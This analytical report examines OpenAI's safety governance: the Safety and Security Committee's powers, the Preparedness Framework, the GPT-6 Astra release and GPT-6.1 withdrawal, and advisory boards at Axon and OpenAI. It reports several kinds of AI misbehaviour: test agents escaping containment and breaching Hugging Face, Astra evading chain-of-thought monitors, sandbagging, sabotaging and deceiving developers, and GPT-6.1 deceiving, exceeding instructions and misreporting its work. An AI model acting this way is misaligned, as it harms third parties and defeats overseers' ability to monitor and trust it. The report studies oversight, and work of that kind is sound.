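In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object on conditions, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) list the conditions.

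| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in developing and deploying models | The board document of September 2024 that defines its authority |
| Approval | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security | The contract, and what counts as a safety or security action |
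| Halting releases | The SSC can require safeguards, or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | When and why it has used this power |
| Information | The SSC's chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information its directors get | What the chair has received |
| Resources | The company supplies the staff and services that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides any dispute | The support agreement, and what the company has supplied |

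If the committee has an approval right, OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee agrees, whereas if it only has a power to halt, the model goes out unless the committee acts in time, which is harder for directors with other jobs. The California agreement provides for both, but describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". Under the Preparedness Framework in force before the Recapitalization, OpenAI did not need the committee's approval for every release. The right may therefore be narrower than it sounds, though only the contract could confirm this.

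OpenAI must give California's attorney general the contract, any material amendment to it, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Executives therefore can't weaken the SSC without telling a public official, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. This is an improvement on the board that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft, whose threshold for review was secret. The public gets less information. When CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty.

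The SSC's power to act even when the thresholds permit release is useful because thresholds can be badly drafted. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It added that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process". The SSC could have demanded the safeguards under either reading, but it is not publicly known whether it discussed them.

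### Two formal delays

A few days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

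Six months later Kolter answered the question in court, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reported his statement that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". A September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has followed the restructuring, quotes more of his testimony. He added that "in many other times as well" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, that this had also delayed models, and that there had been no pushback.

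Kolter had a stake in the answer, since he was describing his own committee at a trial about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. But he gave it under oath, and it was specific enough to be embarrassing if false. The two delays count as reversals unless management had already decided to wait. The committee may already have acted by the November interview, despite his silence then, but he did not date the delays and both could have come later.

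He spoke of requests on both occasions, but the agreements let the committee "require" safeguards and halt releases. He may just have been polite, knowing he could insist. Still, there is no public evidence that the committee has ever issued an order.

Two delays mean little without the number of releases the committee reviewed. OpenAI made at least six major releases from September 2024 to the testimony in May 2026. It released o1, then o3 and o4-mini, which share a system card cited in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. *State of OpenAI 2026* (2026), a timeline of the company's announcements, adds GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in the second half of 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in early 2026.

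If both formal requests for delay concerned releases on this list, the committee delayed a third of them. The true share is probably lower, because six is a minimum and either request may have concerned some other product. But it would be as low as 3.3%, the rate at which the boards in the Israeli minutes voted against their chief executives, only if OpenAI had brought the committee about sixty releases. Two delays is therefore not a suspiciously low number, even though the comparison somewhat favors the SSC, since asking for a delay is milder than voting against the chief executive.

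The "many other times" are harder to reconcile with six launches. With two formal delays and many informal ones, either nearly every major release slipped at some point or the committee reviews much more than the major releases. A dated list of the models it reviewed would show which is true without revealing anything about its deliberations.

### What "no pushback" could mean

Executives may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee's authority and know it can insist. If the committee has a working veto, outsiders would normally see executives comply without arguing. Executives may also have accepted the delays because they caused very little disruption. A model with no announced launch date can slip by a week without anyone noticing, and its engineers may be glad of the time. Kolter's answer is consistent with both explanations, and with the committee asking for a delay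 only when it expects management to agree.

To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know how long each delay lasted, what launch date management had planned and what changed in the model before release. The most informative case would be a delay that gave a competitor an advantage. Mira Murati reportedly refused such a delay before the GPT-4o launch, when the SSC did not yet exist. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 during what it called a "Code Red", and if the committee had delayed that model, the lack of pushback would be impressive. Kolter is not reported to have named either of the models the committee delayed.

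He could also speak only about resistance he knew of. An executive who resented a delay might have complained to Altman instead, or brought the next model to the committee later, leaving less time for questions.

The testimony is therefore good evidence that the SSC does not approve everything it gets, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a release the company badly wanted.

### Whose directors they are

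SSC members have a more secure position than the staff on the Safety Advisory Group because they are directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, but most of them are also directors of the company. In early September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted nine of the Foundation's ten directors on both boards, all except Kolter. The committee members on both boards were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.

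OpenAI can make a reasonable case for the overlap between the committee and the board. Directors know what the company is building and hear about problems sooner. The company's charter also requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. But nobody can observe what a director privately considers, and the same people have to think about revenue at other meetings.

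Some committee members also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of OpenAI, he also holds shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. In a letter described in a news report on ArcaMax, the campaign group EyesOnOpenAI called such holdings "evidence of self-dealing". These ties give one of the people who can delay a release a financial interest in OpenAI's growth, but the complaint is about a purchase of computing power and doesn't show that D'Angelo was lenient in reviewing any model.

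The members all serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that anyone works for the committee full-time. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but the company employs them, so the committee depends on the organisation it oversees for its technical evidence. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it has announced are for grantmaking and general operations. For instance, OpenAI named its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead a programme that will fund independent testing and safety research. The Foundation has enough money to hire staff for the committee. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the size of its endowment.

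Under the California agreement, the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what resources it reasonably needs from the company. If the SSC lacks staff, the directors have either not asked for them or not insisted. Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see a need. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research, it would be unfair to read his answer as denying that the SSC has a role, but "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body that can halt the company's releases.

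### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his government role, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

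OpenAI had promised both states that, within a year of the restructuring, it would have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano had joined both boards, which would not have fulfilled that promise. But according to the Foundation's own announcement, he is only a non-voting observer at the company, much like Kolter. His appointment therefore clearly meets Delaware's version of the requirement, that at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board.

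California's wording is more awkward. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the existing directors should have given up a seat on the company's board, and a newcomer doesn't count. If it means a director in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The second reading is more natural, because the point was to have a second independent director, and when that person joined hardly matters. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though it calls it the bare minimum and points out that nine of eleven directors still sit on both boards. Unless the committee's other members have changed, three of its five members also sit on both.

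Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wants a compliant reviewer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can say very little about the committee he has joined by that standard, since even its two delays became public only because Musk sued.

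### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models were unreleased, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in. But the SSC also oversees safety during model development, and OpenAI's staff had made several decisions that a safety committee might have wanted to hear about.

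Not For Private Gain sets out this timeline, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. A team noticed unusual behaviour by the agents as early as May but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". OpenAI fixed a related fault in early July and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

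Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the committee knew any of this at the time. If no one told it in June, the failure was in reporting to the committee. If someone did tell it and it let the tests continue, it either misjudged the danger or deferred to staff who had misjudged it. It may also have objected without success, though no public evidence suggests this. A dated record of what the committee received would distinguish between these possibilities.

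The agreements entitle Kolter to the safety information that the company shares with its own board. If executives don't tell that board about a worrying test, he has no right under this provision to hear of it, and nobody has broken the rule. The committee can ask questions, but it depends on management for information, much as the directors did when Tasha McCauley was on the board.

OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the incident. That is better than leaving the executives to investigate themselves, but the committee will be examining a failure in processes it was supposed to oversee, and its own conduct may need investigating too. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired have also taken their case to the committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its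 own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

### The September critique and the missing report

The people behind Not For Private Gain have viewed some of OpenAI's changes favorably. In November 2025 the coalition called the restructuring a "substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal, although it still thought the outcome contrary to the charitable mission. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, one of the September report's five signatories, had told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

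Ten months later, the signatories graded OpenAI on each of its commitments. They marked the SSC's power to halt releases "compliant" based on Kolter's testimony, but its approval right only "presumed compliant" because OpenAI has published nothing about the contract. They marked the company's duty to supply staff and resources "potentially noncompliant", and gave the same grade to the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters, partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

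The last of these grades goes further than the evidence supports. The incident shows that safeguards failed, but not that directors were thinking of shareholders when they relied on them. The complaint about staff is stronger. It also rests on a lack of public evidence, but OpenAI could refute it with a short list of names. A further complaint, that OpenAI had not appointed a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, was out of date within days, when Christiano joined.

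OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report directly. When it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation said that the SSC provided governance "across all of OpenAI" and that the Foundation was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Kolter's testimony that he met no resistance is the most concrete support for that view.

OpenAI also promised California that it would publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year. The coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face incident, when the committee had delayed models and why, and whether it had reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. The coalition also wanted the board document of September 2024. The agreement doesn't require the report to mention the committee. The first anniversary of the restructuring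 passed in late October 2026, and by early December there was still no sign of a report. OpenAI might argue that "annually" gives it until the end of the calendar year.

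## GPT-6 Astra: one model released, the next withheld

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes in at the end of a process in which OpenAI's staff test a model and its executives decide what to do with it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after giving the model its highest danger rating for cyberattacks. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

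### Who decides what under the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of the framework sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

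A few words in OpenAI's text settle most questions of authority.

| Question | Who settles it | The wording |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover a doubtful case? | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | "making the final determination" |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | SAG, from the test results | "Determine that the capability threshold has been crossed" |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | SAG gives an opinion | "recommend deployment" |
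| Does the model go out? | The chief executive or a designee | "all final decisions" |
| Must leaders follow SAG, or wait for it? | No | "approve or reject"; "without the SAG's participation" |
| Can anyone overrule the leaders? | The board | "may reverse a decision" |

SAG's power over doubtful cases is useful because if an executive said that a model was exempt from review and there was any doubt about it, the question would go to SAG. Mira Murati testified that Altman once made such a claim. SAG also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

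Version 2 of the framework gives pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be sufficient for Critical models, it must "halt further development". OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra was the first model to test either statement.

### From the summer pause to GPT-6.2

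Most of the dates below come from two posts OpenAI published before the release, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The dates of the September pause come from *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November.

| When (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
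| 7 August | It concludes that Astra may be Critical for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | It discloses the pause, says its largest planned training run is still on hold, and promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run, which is for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and describes the safeguards |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
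| 28 September | It confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By early December | It has released GPT-6.2 Astra |

The September pause began after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The results listed in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, include escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. These findings are uncomfortable to publish, and they suggest that the engineers used the pause for real work.

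It is much harder to establish who made these decisions. In its posts of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September, OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and mentioned neither SAG nor the SSC. If the company followed its framework, SAG assessed Astra's capabilities and safeguards, and Altman or a designee approved the release. The SSC could have halted it and, depending on what its unpublished contract covers, may have had to approve it. This account is inferred from the rules, and the three posts don't confirm that anyone did what the rules assign to them.

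For GPT-6.1, the public at least knows that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for withholding the model. Her staff's tests presumably mattered a great deal, but she may have been explaining a decision that someone else made. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) attributes the decision only to OpenAI.

OpenAI has been more specific about who can stop a training run. Under the monitoring rules it described on 18 August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before the Hugging Face break-in came to light, the default was to continue.

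### Whether OpenAI wrote the standard to fit Astra

The timing of Astra's release gives reason for suspicion. By 18 August, OpenAI was already describing Astra as one of its "upcoming models". On 1 September, it published the Critical rating, the safeguards the rating required and its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, all in a single post. It released the model two days later. Outsiders could not examine the standard before learning that Astra had met it. The public sequence would have looked the same if executives had settled on the release in August and asked staff for a standard the model would pass.

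The published standard is also loosely worded. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing the model and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions that the model takes unprompted. OpenAI published results for both requirements but did not say what results would pass. In tests that tried to get around the model's restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, drawing on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave each model very hard hacking tasks and watched whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

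These are large improvements, but a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have held Astra back, or whether anyone had chosen a figure in advance. Version 2 requires OpenAI to identify "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so the figures should exist. Publishing them and the dates when staff set them would do much to address the suspicion. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4o, when it said it had registered its persuasion thresholds before the experiments.

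The single post may have an innocent explanation. Under Version 2, staff start on safeguards as soon as a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding, so a company will often have the safeguards ready when it confirms the rating.

OpenAI accepted delays and restrictions over the summer that are harder to explain if the review was only for show. It kept its largest planned run on hold until late August and wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. But much of this followed the Hugging Face break-in, which would have pushed almost any company to tighten its security, so the review of Astra can't explain all of it. The finding of 7 August did have some effect of its own, because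 from then on OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only in training and tests.

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt development depends on how the instruction is read. Some Astra training continued on a smaller scale through August, and the large run restarted four days before the Critical rating. OpenAI could fairly argue that the halt applies only once a model is Critical, and only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it had done by the time it announced the rating. But under that reading the rule might never stop any development, because the company controls the date of the rating. A stricter rule would start the halt at the first credible warning, which in this case came on 7 August.

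### No new framework before the release

OpenAI appears to have released Astra without first updating the framework. On 18 August it promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework", and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that month that another version was in preparation. But on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked the framework's name to the announcement of Version 2 and repeated the old definition of Critical almost word for word.

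As of early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a Version 3. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. At that point OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

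OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework but had not promised to, and it did describe safeguards for Critical models in a blog post. But a blog post, unlike a change to the framework, does not have to go through SAG. SAG may well have helped write the new standard. If it did, saying so in the post would have strengthened OpenAI's case.

### What OpenAI knew on release day

The *Safety overview* (2026) that OpenAI published with the model includes findings that a company wanting only a favourable verdict would have had reason to leave out. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers or acts. Astra was better than Sol at controlling these notes and less likely to put incriminating information in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes carried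 out sabotage undetected.

This weakens one of the safeguards that OpenAI relied on for a Critical model. OpenAI answered that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company was therefore relying more heavily on the good behaviour of Astra, which it had called its "most aligned model to date".

On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from simulations in which Astra attacked targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Jackson quotes examples, such as fake identities that the model used to deceive developers. Astra often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but the institute's Robert Kirk said it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. The results suggest that OpenAI's tests missed something, but they don't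 show that anyone decided the outcome of the review in advance, since honest reviewers also miss things.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users asked without checking with them. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model reportedly failed to tell people what it had and hadn't done. Jain described a "trade-off" in which a model that stays strictly within its task may also give up too easily when it meets an obstacle.

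The "bar" was probably a separate standard for behaviour, because deception is not one of the framework's three areas and Version 2 sets no level of deception that would by itself block a release. After the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and similar problems as grounds to block a launch, even when other results looked good. GPT-6.1 is the clearest case so far of OpenAI keeping that promise.

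The decision put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. Its annual developer conference was the next day, some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals gained time to catch up. Jackson expected cynics to call the announcement a stunt to make the product seem powerful, but pointed to signs, which OpenAI would have noticed beforehand, that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. A stunt is possible, but the timing would have been odd.

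A more plausible rival explanation is outside pressure. OpenAI had recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Its own training pause was still in force. At that point, even executives with little interest in safety tests might have hesitated to release a model known to deceive people and exceed its instructions. The tests would then have justified a decision motivated by fear of another scandal. This explanation would be weaker if OpenAI withheld a model with similar test results when it was under less pressure.

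Even so, GPT-6.1 is the best-documented reversal at OpenAI. The public knows the model, the planned month and the reason, whereas the models behind the SSC's two formal delays are unknown. The case also shows that a release date set in advance doesn't by itself prove that the decision is final. OpenAI had planned the October release before it finished judging the model, as it had with GPT-4o, but this time it dropped the plan.

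The reversal shows that test results could change what management did. It leaves open whether SAG or anyone else could have stopped the model if Altman had wanted to release it, because there is no public sign that he did. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit", but his main objection is that leaving such decisions to any private company is negligent, since a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway.

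OpenAI also said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it tried to fix the faults. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, when the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, so customers waited about two months at most beyond the original date. An outsider would want to compare the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same deception tests to judge whether the delay improved the product. A large improvement would show that the review worked, but if the scores barely changed, OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release.

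The suspicious reading of Astra's release and the favourable reading of GPT-6.1's cancellation can both be true. Executives may have been determined to release Astra, a major new model in which they had invested heavily, but much more willing to give up an update that would have followed it within weeks. The public evidence is stronger for the cancellation, because OpenAI confirmed and explained it. The suspicion about Astra is based only on the order of dates and on missing pass marks.

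### The advisory group's place in the new rules

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

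SAG has a smaller part in it. OpenAI must document why a model's risks are acceptable, and SAG's recommendations inform that document "as available and appropriate". Read literally, this wording would allow OpenAI to complete the justification without hearing from SAG. SAG is only one of seven parties that may propose changes to the rules, alongside the general counsel and the executives, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process.

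This may matter less than it seems. The new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release, so SAG keeps its role there. "As available" may only reflect that outside experts, whom the same sentence mentions, don't advise on every model. The new rules are also stricter in one respect, because OpenAI must publish material changes within 30 days, with its reasons, and present them to the SSC. If OpenAI does rewrite the Preparedness Framework, it will be worth checking whether the new version still requires SAG's assessment or makes it optional too.

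SAG also depends on the people who run the tests and write up the results. A report that OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness team is disputed. The May document lists a Head of Preparedness, so the post existed then, but a job title is little indication of how many people work under it.

The departure of David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, is better established. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that by early October he had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The two pauses and the cancelled release support that reply. Robinson was well placed to know whether staff wrote the reports to inform decisions or to justify them afterwards, so his criticism deserves weight. But "broken" could mean many things, and he is not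 reported to have alleged that executives fixed the result of any particular review.

### A review before each stage

In November OpenAI described a rule that could matter more than any single decision about Astra. The rule requires one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. Astra had already had to pass a similar check, an alignment test, before staff could use it.

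The earlier review takes place when no customers are waiting and no launch date is at stake, so reviewers face less pressure to approve than Murati's teams did in the week before GPT-4o. Its effect depends largely on whether the reviewers can refuse on their own authority or, like SAG, only advise.

Outsiders will find this review even harder to check than the one before release. Reporters and customers notice when OpenAI cancels a launch, but a model that never gets past the research stage leaves no public trace. Each year, OpenAI could publish how many models entered each review and how many the reviewers sent back, without naming the models.

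## Two advisory boards that said no: Axon in 2022 and OpenAI's wellbeing council in 2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, outsiders could not tell whether any reviewer had the power to insist on it. In two other cases, one at the police-technology company Axon and one at OpenAI, the reviewers were boards of outside experts that could only advise. Each board opposed a product its company's chief executive wanted, and both companies later backed down. Both objections became public, so outsiders can at least try to work out how much the boards influenced those decisions.

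### Axon's vote on armed drones

Axon makes the Taser stun gun, body cameras and police software. In early 2022 it counted about 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 US law enforcement agencies as clients. Its AI ethics board, formed in 2018, had some influence. Members said their advice had kept facial recognition out of Axon's products and led to the withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media.

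Axon asked its advisory board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, to be used only where a drone might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the trial. *ION Takeaways*, published by the Policing Project, the group at New York University's law school that supplied the board's staff, summarises the reasons. The majority accepted that the drones might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt safeguards, but objected that police had already misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people under restraint, and that some agencies failed to enforce their own rules. The board knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also drew up conditions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons.

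On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, a use the board had never evaluated. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board, a step its operating principles required.

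Nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, the company had rushed ahead in a way that was "more than any of us can abide". Since only eight members had voted against the police trial, at least one of the nine must have voted for it. That member presumably resigned over the school plan or how Smith announced it, not out of opposition to all armed drones.

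### Why Axon paused

On Sunday 5 June, three days after the announcement, Axon said it was pausing the project "in light of feedback". By then, one member had told Reuters about the nine resignations (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Smith said it was unfortunate that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions.

The board's vote did not cause the pause, because Smith announced a much larger plan within weeks of the vote. Investors don't seem to have caused it either, since Axon's shares rose nearly 6% on the announcement. The remaining candidates are the resignations and the wider public criticism, but three days is too short to separate their effects. The resignations probably mattered a great deal, because they made the dispute about Axon's own ethics advisers losing faith in the company, rather than just about a drone.

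Axon also lost little by pausing the project. Police Magazine quotes Smith as saying that the school drone was "an idea, not a product", and that the delivery date he had mentioned was not a launch timeline. Axon did not give up on the idea, either. The resigning members' later report described the company as still pushing weaponised drones at its own conference, and The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones. In late 2022 Axon set up a new ethics council which, according to Schuett and colleagues, comments on a limited number of products. Board members can use the threat of resignation only once, and after they leave, management decides who advises it next.

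### Adult mode

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The council had eight members, mostly specialists in psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it could not halt a release. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

Within hours, Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would relax its restrictions and, from December, allow erotica for verified adults. He had not warned his staff. Fortune (2025) reported that when critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

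The public knows of the council's response from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets summarised. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI briefed the council in January and the members unanimously objected. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

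The worry about minors was well founded. At one stage, OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would have looked for erotica.

OpenAI had first moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again to concentrate on work that was "a higher priority for more users", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. It still intended to release the feature. Futurism, summarising the Journal's report, put the launch about a month away. On 26 March, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

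### Beiermeister's dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed adult mode internally. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which also drew on the Journal, the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

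Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, called the dismissal "shady", but the public evidence for retaliation is little more than the timing. An executive who opposes a product can also face an unrelated complaint. Neither OpenAI's account nor the suspicion of retaliation deserves much confidence until we know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her were those she had argued with over adult mode.

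Even if OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was true, other staff could not check it either, so the dismissal may have discouraged them from objecting. The council's members had less to fear because they had careers outside the company.

### What made OpenAI retreat

OpenAI was still planning a launch two months after the council objected, so the objection was not enough by itself. But it may have had some effect. When OpenAI shelved the feature, it said it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, which is close to the council's worry about dependence. Either the advice eventually persuaded someone, or it gave management a respectable reason for a decision made on other grounds.

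OpenAI had several other reasons to shelve erotic ChatGPT. Some investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that same week it had listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, had alarmed investors. People had used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

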